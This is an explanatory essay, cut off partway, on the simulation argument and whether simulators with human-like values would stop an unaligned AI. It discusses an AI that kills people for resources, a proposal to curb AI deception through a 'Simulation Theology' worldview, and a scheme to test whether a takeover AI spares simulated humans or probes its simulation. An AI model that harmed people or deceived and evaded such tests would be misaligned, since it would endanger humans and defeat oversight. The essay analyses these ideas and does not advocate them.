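# The simulation hypothesis and whether simulators with human-like values would stop an unaligned AI

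## What is being claimed when people say that simulators would stop a dangerous AI?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computer simulation run by someone outside it. If it is true, the planets and the people on them still exist, but as processes in a computer in another world. Whoever runs the simulation is a simulator. The simulators might be people, the descendants of people, aliens or an AI. They might also be simulated themselves, since a simulated civilization could build computers and run its own simulations. The world that nobody simulates is called base reality.

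Most modern discussion of the hypothesis goes back to Bostrom (2003), who asked in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* what a mature civilization might do with its computers. A mature civilization (Bostrom's word is "posthuman") has most of the technology that physical law allows. It might run ancestor-simulations, which simulate the history of people like its own ancestors in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom's simulation argument holds that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations reach maturity, almost no mature civilizations run ancestor-simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated. A person can accept this argument and still reject the hypothesis, as Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*.

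In Bostrom's account, simulators of this kind could monitor everything that happens in the world they run and override its physical laws. If someone inside noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation from there. Bostrom also assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, as a brain does. That assumption matters to the claim about rescue, because simulated people who felt nothing would not need saving.

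An unaligned AI is an AI far more capable than people that pursues goals which conflict with human survival or welfare. Researchers who fear that such a system could end humanity worry that almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy, more material and fewer rivals able to switch the system off. They do not usually assume that it would hate us. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post, explains that the AI might kill people for the resources they use, or build industry so fast that it wrecks the human habitat. People who take the danger seriously still disagree about its size. One commenter on the post agreed that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. The commenter guessed that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer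 to a month than a year.

### The claim and its four steps

The intervention claim is that simulators with human-like values would stop an unaligned AI inside the simulation and leave the simulated people alive. "Human-like values" here means concern for roughly what people care about on reflection, including the survival and welfare of simulated people. The definition mentions simulated people because a simulator could love music, justice and its own children and still think of us the way we think of characters in a game.

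For the claim to protect us, four things have to be true. Suppose that an unaligned AI has in fact appeared, and take each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. Our world is a simulation.
2. Its simulators have human-like values.
3. They are willing to interfere in a world that is already running.
4. Their response to the unaligned AI leaves the people here alive.

Any of these claims can be false even if all the claims above it are true. Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, describe a world in which the first is true and the second is false. Their simulator is itself an unaligned AI, a "paperclip maximizer" (the stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible). It simulates species like ours to get a sample of the AIs they build, and it is indifferent to their suffering. Such a simulator would have no reason to stop our unaligned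 AI, because it runs the simulation to get that AI.

The third step concerns whether the simulators would be willing to stop the AI, since they almost certainly could. Simulators who wish us well might still hold back because they want to learn how our history turns out, or because they think a world has a right to its own course. The fourth step can fail even if the simulators care and act. For example, they might restart our world from 1990 and steer it away from the AI. They might consider that a rescue, but everyone born since 1990 would be gone.

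Since each step presupposes the ones before it, the chance that we get rescued in this way is a product:

P(rescue) = P(simulated) × P(human-like values, if simulated) × P(willing to interfere, if both) × P(people survive, if all three)

There are some published figures for the first factor, the probability that we are simulated. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's credence roughly evenly over the three options of the simulation argument, which gives the hypothesis about a third. In his later FAQ he says only that it has a "substantial probability" and declines to be more specific. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, by Harris, gives credences of about 20% for Bostrom and about 25% for the philosopher David Chalmers. Nobody has comparable figures for the other three factors, so the following calculations are illustrations, not estimates. If the first factor is a third,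 a reader who gives 80% to each of the other three ends up at about 17%, and a reader who gives each of them 50% ends up at about 4%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that we are simulated cannot think rescue by simulators more likely than that, however confident they are that the simulators are kind.

The four steps should not be estimated separately and then multiplied, because what supports one can count against another. According to *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), most benevolent AIs would not create simulations of the past with human suffering in them, so if our world has a host, that host is probably more or less indifferent to us. This badly weakens step two but barely affects step one. In the paper's illustrative figures, the probability of the simulation hypothesis drops only from 99.999% to 99.9%,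 because the simulations run by indifferent or evil hosts could still far outnumber the real worlds.

*The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) starts from the same suffering but lowers a different probability. Over history people have widened the circle of beings whose interests they count, and Facal infers that simulators would most probably see simulated beings as moral subjects, which supports step two. But such simulators seem less likely to run a world with this much evil in it, so Facal concludes that the evil makes the simulation hypothesis less likely. The two papers disagree about which factor the suffering reduces, but the product falls either way, so the disagreement matters little to somebody hoping to be rescued.

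The product also leaves out the possibility that simulators who care nothing for us would stop an AI for their own reasons. Bostrom's FAQ mentions that simulators could step in to keep a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, and an AI that covered the planet in data centers would be an obvious target. People might survive this by luck. That possibility slightly improves our chances, but it doesn't support the intervention claim, which depends on what the simulators value.

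### Two claims that sound similar

When people say that the simulators would never let an AI take over, they may mean that the simulators would end the simulation (termination) rather than rescue us. The philosopher Preston Greene analyses the possibility that our building simulations, or running experiments to find out whether we live in one, would lead the simulators to terminate our universe. Termination would stop an unaligned AI, but it would ordinarily end everyone else too. The FAQ adds that ending a simulated civilization need not mean ending the individuals in it, and simulators who moved us somewhere safe before ending the simulation would arguably satisfy the fourth step. Without such a transfer, termination is one way the intervention claim could turn out false.

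The other idea that resembles this claim is about the AI's beliefs. An AI might behave well because it suspects that somebody is watching and will punish it for harming us. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which an AI has reason to protect humans because harming them might lead to intervention or termination by the simulators. The paper's hypothesis, which it presents for testing, is that an AI with this worldview would deceive people less. It does not assert that the worldview is true.

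Either claim can be true without the other, because an AI could be deterred in this way in base reality, with no simulators anywhere, and simulators could stop an AI that had never thought about them. An argument for one claim may therefore not support the other, though some objections apply to both. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a superintelligence might think about powerful simulators beyond physics, but replies that it would have no particular reason to believe they care what it does to us. That reply is about the AI's reasoning, but we know no more about such simulators than the AI would, so anyone who finds the reply convincing should also be less sure of step two.

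### Where the claim comes up

The intervention claim appears mostly in forum threads, usually as a sentence or two in a post making some other point. No paper or book seems to defend all four steps together.

The closest thing to a sustained defence is a forum essay, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), though it defends a different claim. Matolcsi imagines that humans in some futures solve alignment and then run simulations in which an unaligned AI appears to have taken over the world. If the AI treats the simulated humans well, the people running the test reward it with ten planets in the real universe, which it may use freely as long as it does not torture sentient beings. If it starts to harm the simulated humans, or tests whether it is in a simulation before making certain required changes to itself, the people running the test step out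 "from behind the curtain" and stop it. The most it can then hope for is a server to run on.

Inside those simulations, something close to the intervention claim is true, because the simulators are humans who have planned to interfere. But Matolcsi's argument is meant to protect people who are not in a simulation. An unaligned AI in base reality, unable to tell whether it is in a simulation, would spare them in case it is, because doing so would use few of its resources. The protection comes from what the AI expects, so no simulator has to intervene in our world. A commenter in *Alignment by default*, a forum debate on whether an AI would spare us in case it is being tested, challenged this kind of scheme by asking why humans with the resources to fool a superintelligence would still need to test their AIs this way.

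Other writers make related arguments. Wei Dai, in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, lists the simulators' altruism among the ways simulated people might escape into a richer universe. *The Simulation Hypothesis and the Heaven Clause*, which its author calls a fun thought experiment, explores why people who build simulations might have to code an afterlife for the inhabitants. Both pieces rely on the second step, that the simulators care about us. They don't require the simulators to stop anything happening here, so they mostly don't address the third step.

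Prominent people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously do not seem to find it reassuring about AI. *When Simulated Worlds Meet Real Concerns*, another forum post, was prompted by a podcast in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy spoke with alarm about extinction from AI and also said he strongly believes we live in a simulation, possibly one run by indifferent operators. The post describes this combination as puzzling, but the two views are consistent, because Yampolskiy accepts the first of the four steps and doubts the second. Bostrom has lately argued that advanced AI may well cause human extinction and that the risk is worth taking. *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk We Have to Take* (Futurism, 2026) reports that his reason, which does not involve simulators, was that AI would probably raise the life expectancy of people now living,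 even if it is quite risky.

### How evidence could bear on the claim

Much of the argument over these steps is about whether some observation counts as evidence. This can be settled with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose you wake up to a wet lawn and wonder whether it rained. The lawn would be wet 95% of the time after rain, and dew would wet it on 19% of mornings without rain. The ratio is 95 to 19, or 5, so the wet lawn favours rain fivefold. You get your new odds by multiplying the old ones by the ratio, so if you began at 1 to 4 (a 20% chance of rain), you are now at 5 to 4 (about 56%). Now suppose that a neighbour's sprinkler soaks the lawn on 95% of dry nights. The ratio falls to 1, so the same wet lawn is not evidence for or against rain.

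Some observations would be far more likely if the simulation hypothesis were true than if it were false. Bostrom's FAQ gives the example of a window that pops up, announces that you are living in a simulation and invites you to click for more information. More ordinary evidence would affect the hypothesis's probability indirectly, through the other two options in the simulation argument. The hypothesis would become less likely if we found that some hazard destroys practically every civilization before it matures, because few mature civilizations would exist to run simulations. It would become more likely if our own civilization came close to maturity with no such hazard in sight.

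## Does the simulation argument give good reason to think we are simulated?

In the simulation argument, Bostrom takes ordinary science at face value and uses it to estimate how many simulated people mature civilizations could create. If simulated people would vastly outnumber the people in base reality, he argues, each of us should suspect that we are simulated. This differs from the old puzzle about a brain in a vat, which is only about how you can be certain that nothing is deceiving you.

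### What a mature civilization could compute

The argument depends on the assumption that a suitably programmed computer would have experiences, which Bostrom calls substrate-independence. His version says only that copying the computations of a human brain in fine detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would be enough. This is weaker than the claim that any program that behaves like a person is conscious. He does not defend the assumption in the paper.

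Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, holds that the usual reasons for believing we are simulated are not good ones. He suspects that experience depends on biological processes such as electrical oscillations in neurons, which a computer could represent without having. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a computer really affect one another, so the machine would have the pattern of the oscillations and not just a description of it. In Nautilus' *The simulated world according to David Chalmers*, he also imagines replacing the neurons in a brain one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. He finds it implausible that consciousness would fade during the process or vanish at some particular chip, so he thinks the finished silicon brain is probably conscious. Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone could make such replacements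 without changing how the person behaves. Chalmers grants that the biological view is a serious possibility. If it is correct, the simulation argument fails at its first step.

Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The low figure is scaled up from a piece of retina whose function engineers have replicated, and the higher ones are based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. To estimate the operations in all human mental history, he multiplies by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and arrives at roughly 10^33 to 10^36. (The multiplication actually gives about fifteen times as much, 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.) He also estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet, built using only designs we already understand, might perform 10^42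 operations per second. It could then simulate all human mental history in a small fraction of a second.

These figures cover only the brains. Simulating the whole universe down to its particles would take far more computing power, but Bostrom thinks simulators could leave most of it out, since they only have to keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong. They could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in the view through an electron microscope when somebody looks. Computers are harder to fake because they rely on microscopic processes that we don't watch but whose results we check. A simulation might have to model them down to single logic elements. Bostrom thinks simulators could manage this for today's computers, though he notes that our machines might one day take more computing power to simulate than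 our nervous systems. His argument therefore doesn't require simulating every particle, which some physicists have argued is impossible.

### The formula and the three options

If simulations are that cheap, their number depends mostly on how many civilizations mature and how many of those want to run them. Bostrom's formula uses four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at about our level that survive to reach maturity.
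- f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that have at least some members with the interest and the resources.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

They are related as follows:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

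For example, if there are 100 civilizations like ours and f_P is 0.1, ten of them mature. If f_I is also 0.1, one of those ten runs ancestor-simulations, and if N_I is 1,000, it runs 1,000 of them. There are then 1,000 simulated histories and 100 unsimulated ones, a ratio of ten to one. The formula gives the same result, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 and 10/(10 + 1) is about 91%, the share of histories that are simulated. The 1 in the denominator is the unsimulated history that every civilization has, whether or not it matures.

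The result collapses if maturity or interest is rare enough, but a large number of simulations can bring it back:

| f_P | f_I | N_I | Simulated histories per unsimulated one | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 99.99% |

A billion is a reasonable number here. Even at the corrected upper estimate of the computation needed, the planet-sized computer could run tens of thousands of human histories per second, and a mature civilization might own many such computers for a long time. Bostrom therefore treats N_I as enormous. It follows that f_P is close to 0, f_I is close to 0, or f_sim is close to 1, which are the argument's three options.

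Civilizations could fail to mature without going extinct, either by collapsing or by staying at roughly our level for a very long time. If AIs usually destroyed their makers, that would also lower f_P, unless the AIs then ran the simulations themselves. The second option requires mature civilizations to be remarkably alike. Either nearly all of them ban ancestor-simulations and enforce the ban on every member, or nearly everyone in them loses interest in running any. Bostrom suggests that a vastly intelligent civilization might learn little from such simulations and have more efficient ways of enjoying itself, such as stimulating the brain's reward centers directly.

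Chalmers gives a more general version of the argument in *Précis of Reality+*. He defines a "sim blocker" as anything that prevents the creation of many more humanlike beings in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones, and concludes that if there are no sim blockers, we are probably simulated. Bostrom's first two options are sim blockers. Chalmers adds several more, including that conscious simulated people are impossible, that simulating them takes too much computing power, and that simulators avoid making their creations conscious. Another, from his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, is that we might be the only humanlike civilization in the galaxy and happen never to run a simulation. This seems more plausible than thousands of civilizations all failing to run simulations or choosing not to.

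Chalmers also finds a small logical fault in Bostrom's third option, which in the 2003 abstract is that we are almost certainly simulated. If most people with experiences like ours are simulated but nobody here knows it, then the first two options are false, yet a sensible person might give the simulation hypothesis a credence of only one third. The reasoning supports high confidence that either something keeps the number of simulated people down or we are simulated.

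### From most people to you

Even if you learned that f_sim is 91%, you would still need a reason to apply that figure to yourself. Bostrom's reason is the indifference principle: if a share x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, then your credence that you are simulated should be x.

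He compares this to carrying a particular DNA sequence. Suppose that 60% of the population has a sequence in their junk DNA that has no noticeable effect. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. The carriers have different personalities and lives, but that shouldn't change your confidence, because none of these differences are connected to the sequence.

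A betting argument supports the same conclusion. If nearly everyone is simulated, nearly everyone would win by betting that they are and lose by betting that they aren't. Bostrom's FAQ applies this reasoning to the common objection that we could be an early generation, living before anyone has built the simulations. We could be, but if everyone who ever has experiences like ours made that guess, most of them would be wrong.

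Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), was willing to accept that most people with experiences like ours will turn out to be simulated, but he objected to the inference that we are probably simulated ourselves. He argued that the indifference principle, if true, must be an instance of some more general rule, and that the obvious general rule leads to contradictions. His example involves a woman who stubbed her toe last night while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. A "suman" is either an unsimulated person who has had that experience or a simulated person who has not.

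If over 90% of people are simulated, then well over 85% are sumans, because hardly anyone has stubbed a toe in those circumstances. If the woman sets her credences by these shares, she is more than 90% confident that she is simulated and more than 85% confident that she is a suman, so she must be at least 75% confident that she is both. But by definition a simulated suman has not had the experience, and she knows that she has.

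The obvious reply is that her sore toe is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is simulated. Weatherson asks what justifies treating it as irrelevant to the latter. He argues that even if we have no reason to think our evidence is likelier in base reality than in a simulation, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to think it equally likely in both. Some philosophers also believe that evidence includes things outside the mind. On their view, a person who sees a table has the table as evidence, while a simulated person with the same experience has something else. People in base reality would then have evidence that they are not simulated, even if they couldn't prove that they had it. Weatherson concludes that someone who knows that most humanlike beings are simulated may still be confident of not being one of them, though he does not say that such confidence is required.

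Bostrom summarizes his 2005 reply to Weatherson in *The Simulation Argument*, his annotated list of the debate. He says that Weatherson misinterprets the principle, offers no sound argument against the correct reading, and does not address the reasons given for it in 2003. The 2003 paper does restrict the principle to people with no information about which of the observers they are, and it does not offer a rule for every property one could invent. This answers the objection about sumans, but it doesn't settle whether people in base reality have the extra evidence.

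Chalmers has a more useful reply. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just taken an undetectable drug that makes them hallucinate an ordinary scene. You seem to see a cat. Even if you did not take the drug and the cat is real, it would be unreasonable to be much more than 50% confident that it is there. Learning about the drug undermines your evidence that the cat is there, and most philosophers who count external things as evidence accept that other information can undermine such evidence. Learning that 91% of people like you are simulated should undermine your evidence in the same way.

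Bostrom also argues for the principle from the case where 100% of people with our observations are simulated, in which we could deduce that we are too. He says it is plausible, then, that our credence should rise smoothly toward certainty as the share rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. He repeated this argument in a reply that Schwitzgebel (2011) posted as *Bostrom's response to my discussion*. But the smooth rise makes sense only for someone with no private evidence. Someone with a reliable negative gene test can be confident that they don't carry a sequence that 99.9% of people carry, and would have to give up that confidence only if the share were exactly 100%. Weatherson and Bostrom disagree about whether we have such private evidence. The betting argument is stronger, because simulated and unsimulated people with the same experiences can't notice any difference on which to base different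 bets.

Philosophers still disagree about cases of this kind. In Adam Elga's example, a villain called Dr. Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth when its defenders make ten exact duplicates of him, with the same experiences. They tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. The indifference principle implies that his credence that he is a duplicate should be 10/11, so he should not press it. Chalmers is sympathetic to the principle but reports that many philosophers think the original Dr. Evil has reason to believe he is the original. The simulation argument needs only a slightly weaker principle, which is to treat people with the same experiences alike unless there is some special reason to favour one of them. That principle seems right, and the drug case shows how odd it would be to reject it.

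Birch raises a different objection in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*: Bostrom trusts our evidence about what computers can do while doubting our evidence that we live in base reality. If we are simulated, our physics might describe only the simulation. The FAQ replies that if we are not simulated, our evidence about computing is sound and the argument works, and if we are simulated, the third option is true anyway. This reply supports the claim that at least one of the options is true. But it also means that if we are simulated, we know almost nothing about the outside world except that it contains a simulation.

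### The Doomsday argument and the reference class

The indifference principle resembles a premise of the Doomsday argument, which many people think is a bad argument. In the Doomsday argument, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If trillions more were coming, you would be surprisingly early, so you conclude that there will probably not be trillions more.

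Bostrom maintains that the simulation argument needs a much weaker assumption than the Doomsday argument. In the Doomsday argument, we must reason as random members of all humanity even though we know that we live in the early 21st century. The indifference principle applies only when we have no information about which group we are in. Someone can therefore reject the Doomsday reasoning and still accept the indifference principle. According to the summary in Bostrom's list, a later paper on the two arguments concludes that the Doomsday argument fails and the simulation argument succeeds.

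Both arguments still need a reference class, the set of observers among whom you reason as if you were a random member. In a 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom said that the Doomsday argument depends on putting observers who can tell themselves apart into the same class. The simulation argument uses a narrower class, people with "human-type experiences", but its boundaries are unclear. A hunter-gatherer had a human brain but probably no experiences much like reading about computers. A mature civilization might also raise biological people on other planets to re-enact its history, and they would have experiences like ours without being simulated. Chalmers thinks that counting only people whose experiences really resemble ours might change the figures by a couple of orders of magnitude, and that the argument could still hold. He is more concerned about the re-enactors,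 and about humanlike robots outside simulations, because the formula doesn't guarantee that simulated people would outnumber them.

Gizmodo's *There is some hope that we aren't living inside a computer* covers a paper with a more radical objection. The paper argues that no objective criterion fixes the reference class, that narrower and wider classes are equally legitimate, and that some of them lead to reassuring conclusions. For example, if the class includes simulated people who know that they are simulated, then not knowing puts us in a minority of the simulated. This objection casts some doubt on the exact value of f_sim but less on the general result, because if nearly all people who can't tell whether they are simulated are in fact simulated, most choices of class make little difference. To avoid that result, we would need a class in which unsimulated people are common and to which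 we have reason to think we belong.

The choice matters more when the simulated people are unlike us or their worlds unlike ours. Bostrom concentrated on ancestor-simulations because, as the FAQ explains, the method is better supported there. It is less clear that indifference makes sense between you and an observer whose experiences are nothing like yours. A simulator might also simulate only one person in full detail and everybody else just well enough to seem real. Such a simulation contains one mind, about a hundred-billionth as many as a full human history, so most simulated people would live in one only if there were more than about 100 billion of them for every ancestor-simulation.

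Counting observers can also give absurd results. Some cosmological theories predict that, given enough time, random fluctuations will produce huge numbers of short-lived brains in space, called Boltzmann brains, and that a few will happen to have exactly our experiences. They could outnumber both ordinary and simulated people. Crawford, a critic of the simulation argument, concludes that reasoning by numbers must be flawed. Bostrom instead faults the cosmological theories, and says that cosmologists now mostly treat the problem as evidence against such theories. Chalmers gives a reason to treat Boltzmann brains and simulations differently. A Boltzmann brain's apparent knowledge of physics would be worthless, including the physics that led it to suspect it was one, whereas a person in a detailed simulation could still have mostly reliable beliefs.

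The argument faces a further difficulty if the world is infinite, because a fraction of an infinite population is undefined. Bostrom proposes counting the observers within a sphere around some point and letting the sphere grow. The simulated fraction may approach a limit even as the number of observers grows forever.

### A gap in the mathematics

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, corrected an error in Bostrom's original derivation. The derivation used one average population for both civilizations that run simulations and those that don't, so population canceled out. They showed that the formula can fail if the civilizations that run simulations have much smaller populations before they mature than the others do.

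Suppose one civilization dies out before maturity after a trillion people have lived in it, while another matures after only a billion people and then simulates its own history ten times. There are five simulated histories for every real one, so the formula gives an f_sim of 83%. But only 10 billion people are simulated, compared with just over a trillion who are not, so the true share of people who are simulated is about 1%.

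Bostrom and Kulczycki give two repairs. One assumes that civilizations that run simulations and those that don't have average pre-maturity populations that do not differ by an astronomical factor. They illustrate this with a factor of a million, which seems generous. If civilizations that run simulations had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need more than 100 million billion to violate the assumption. A world with a steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that total, and a technological species would probably have matured or died out by then.

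The other repair uses our place in history. Suppose the people in each history are ranked by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, and you are number one billion. Each history contains at most one person with that rank, however many people live in it, so a civilization that takes longer to reach maturity gains no extra weight. If most histories containing such a person are simulated, you probably are too. This inference requires that nothing else about you marks you as unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of something that would. If we knew that every civilization that runs simulations starts within a year of building such a processor, and that these civilizations shut down any simulated civilization that takes much longer, then the decades we have gone without running simulations would be evidence against the simulation hypothesis.

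In *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr (2017) translated both repairs into formal logic and found further errors. The options refer to civilizations that run a "significant number" of simulations, and Wehr calculated how large that number must be. It is about a trillion if populations may differ by a factor of a million and the thresholds for "extremely small" and "almost certainly" are 1% and 99%. The second option is then true if fewer than 1% of mature civilizations ever run a trillion ancestor-simulations, which is much easier to believe than that almost none run any.

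Wehr's point is correct and weakens the argument's rhetorical effect, but does not refute it. The planet-sized computer could run a trillion human histories in under six months, so computing power is not the obstacle. The number of simulations required also falls proportionally as the allowed difference in population shrinks. If the populations differ by at most a factor of ten, about ten million simulations are enough. The main doubt is whether anyone would want to run ten million simulations, let alone a trillion.

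### How much depends on the starting odds

Some public figures have treated the simulation hypothesis as nearly certain, including Elon Musk, who put the chance that we live in base reality at one in billions. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (Kipping, 2020) shows that such a figure leaves out the possibility that nobody ever simulates conscious beings. Kipping, an astronomer, combines Bostrom's first two options into this single hypothesis and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does simulate them. He has no evidence to favour either, so he gives each a starting probability of one half.

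If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody does, there is one base reality and some number N of simulated ones, so the chance that ours is the base is 1/(N + 1). Averaging over the two hypotheses gives:

P(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With a thousand simulations, the probability that we are not simulated is 50.05%. With a trillion it is closer to 50%, but it never falls below that, because the number of simulations matters only if a simulating civilization exists, which is assigned a probability of one half. Kipping also takes into account that we have not created any simulated worlds ourselves, but this barely changes the result.

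The figure of one half comes from the even starting odds, which Kipping chose because he had no better information. If we start with a probability of s that somebody runs simulations, the chance that we are simulated is s × N/(N + 1), or almost exactly s when N is large. Someone who gives equal credence to Bostrom's three options has an s of one third, so their chance of being simulated is also about one third. Kipping suggests that even odds may be too generous to the hypothesis that somebody runs simulations, because it is far more complex. So the calculation is a good answer to Musk, but it does not contradict Bostrom, who never claimed to know that simulations exist.

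Kipping also makes a less obvious choice by treating our existence as equally likely whether or not anyone runs simulations. A disputed rule, the self-indication assumption, instead favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. With a thousand simulations and otherwise the same figures, that rule would raise the probability that we are simulated to 99.8%. The indifference principle does not require this rule, because it applies to where you are within a world of known composition, not to which world is actual.

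Kipping finds that the odds of our being simulated would rise sharply if we started running simulations with conscious inhabitants. We would then know that such simulations are possible, which would remove the half of the calculation that favors our being unsimulated. Suppose base reality runs 1,000 simulations, one in ten of those simulated worlds runs 1,000 of its own, and the worlds at that second level run none. Then 101 worlds would run simulations, and only one of them would be base reality.

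Harris casts doubt on this prediction. Simulations within simulations all draw on the same limited computers in base reality. An attempt to run a simulation might therefore fail in a simulated world but succeed in base reality, so success would be some evidence that we are not in a simulation with tight limits. Harris regards the imagined discovery as evidence for one version of the simulation hypothesis and against another. In the example, the number 101 depends on one simulated world in ten being able to run simulations. If none could, a civilization that succeeded would know it was in base reality. The FAQ acknowledges that most simulated civilizations may never run simulations, because their simulators would prevent it.

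### Would mature civilizations be afraid to run simulations?

Harris's main argument is that almost nobody will run ancestor-simulations, because doing so is dangerous. If a civilization that doesn't know whether it is simulated creates simulated people, they may create simulated people of their own, who may do the same, until the computers in base reality cannot support another layer. Everyone in the layers above it might then cease to exist. Simulators closer to base reality might also end a simulation earlier to protect themselves. Building on Greene's work on termination, Harris concludes that civilizations concerned for their own survival will not run ancestor-simulations, which makes the second option likely and the third less likely.

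People have not been very careful with nuclear weapons or the climate, but Harris gives two reasons to expect a mature civilization to be more careful about creating simulations. First, the climate is a problem of collective action, where each country may gain by polluting even if all of them lose, whereas a civilization has a reason to avoid creating simulations whatever others do. Second, civilizations that have lasted long enough to build the necessary machines are probably fairly good at avoiding danger. Harris also notes the irony that these civilizations abstain because they can't rule out that they are simulated, and their abstaining makes it less likely that anyone is.

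Bostrom replies that nearly all mature civilizations would have to abstain from running simulations. Suppose one civilization in ten matures, and only one in a million of those cares more about running simulations than about the danger. If each of these runs a billion simulations, there are 100 simulated histories for every unsimulated one, and f_sim is 99%. A few reckless members of an otherwise cautious civilization could have the same effect. Harris gives a good reason to expect fewer simulations than computing power would allow, but simulated people would be in the minority only if restraint were nearly universal and well enforced. Harris's reason also doesn't apply to simulators who are sure that they live in base reality, whether or not they are right.

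### How confident should anyone be?

Estimates of the probability that we are simulated vary by a factor of several hundred. Bostrom has given figures of a third and about 20%, Chalmers says "at least 25 percent or so", and Schwitzgebel puts his credence between 0.1% and 1%.

These disagreements are more about sim blockers than about the mathematics. Chalmers makes this clear in his reply to Godfrey-Smith, who does not take the hypothesis seriously. Suppose you are 90% confident that conscious simulated people are impossible, and 90% confident that nobody would make many of them even if they were possible. If the two are independent, the chance that most humanlike beings are simulated is 10% of 10%, or 1%. With 50% confidence in each, it is 25%. Nobody has strong evidence on either question, so it would be hard to show that a credence of 1% or 30% is unreasonable. But the difference is large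 for anyone hoping that simulators will rescue us, since on Schwitzgebel's credence the chance of rescue is at most 1%.

We also can't infer from the argument whether the simulators are benevolent. In the formula, f_I includes any civilization that wants to run ancestor-simulations, whether to study its past, amuse itself or watch people suffer. Bostrom does say that if the second option is true, mature societies contain no fairly wealthy individuals who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them, but it doesn't follow that if there are simulators, they have human desires. A single civilization with quite different motives and enough computers could create most of the simulated people who will ever live.

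## Would whoever runs a simulation share human values?

The second step of the intervention claim, that the simulators have human-like values, needs support from outside the simulation argument, and some comes from the simulators' ancestry. By definition, a civilization that runs ancestor-simulations had forebears like us, and its values may descend from theirs. The pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear calls such simulators our "value function descendants", beings who want roughly what we want, perhaps with the inconsistencies removed. Their literal ancestors would be the people they modelled us on, not us, since they created us.

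If people like us run the simulations, they decide what happens to everyone inside. Philosophy Bear describes this as an ethics exam at the end of history, in which simulated humanity gets whatever treatment humanity would choose to give. Bostrom thinks simulators might conceivably reward people for following familiar moral norms, and finds this slightly more credible because the simulators may descend from humans who recognized those norms.

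But a simulator could inherit its values from humans and still not help us. Philosophy Bear lists fourteen value systems that an all-powerful simulator might have, and several of the recognizably human ones would be bad for us. A simulator might want worship, treat our world as a work of art, or devote itself to a group that doesn't include us. The second step requires concern for simulated people in particular, and the best reason to expect that concern is probably Facal's observation that people have widened their moral circle over time.

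Two of the value systems on the list would give a caring simulator a reason to run worlds like ours. A "diversity utilitarian" wants as much happiness as possible but gives less weight to near-copies of the same happy life. With enough computing power, such a simulator might run out of sufficiently different people who could grow up in bliss. It might then simulate people who grow up in harder conditions and move them to a pleasant afterlife when they die. The other value system comes from the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted humanity to resurrect everyone who had ever died. Because the historical record is incomplete, a civilization with this aim might have to simulate history a vast number of times to recreate everybody.

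A decent civilization might also contain a few cruel or careless people with powerful computers. Philosophy Bear thinks we are unlikely to be in one of their simulations, because illegal simulations would be far rarer than legal ones. This argument requires many legal simulations. A commenter suggested that a humane civilization would refuse to run realistic histories because of the suffering in them. Philosophy Bear replied that a small number of rogues could still create more simulated people than there are real ones. If both are right, almost everyone in a simulation is in one run by a rogue.

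### Cannon's argument that our creators are compassionate

Lincoln Cannon, an American technologist and Mormon philosopher, defends a stronger conclusion: our creators are probably more compassionate than we are. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, offers three options, in the style of Bostrom's argument:

1. Our civilization will probably go extinct before it becomes superhuman.
2. As a superhuman civilization, we will probably centralize power in a "singleton", a single agent or body that controls everything.
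3. Superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are.

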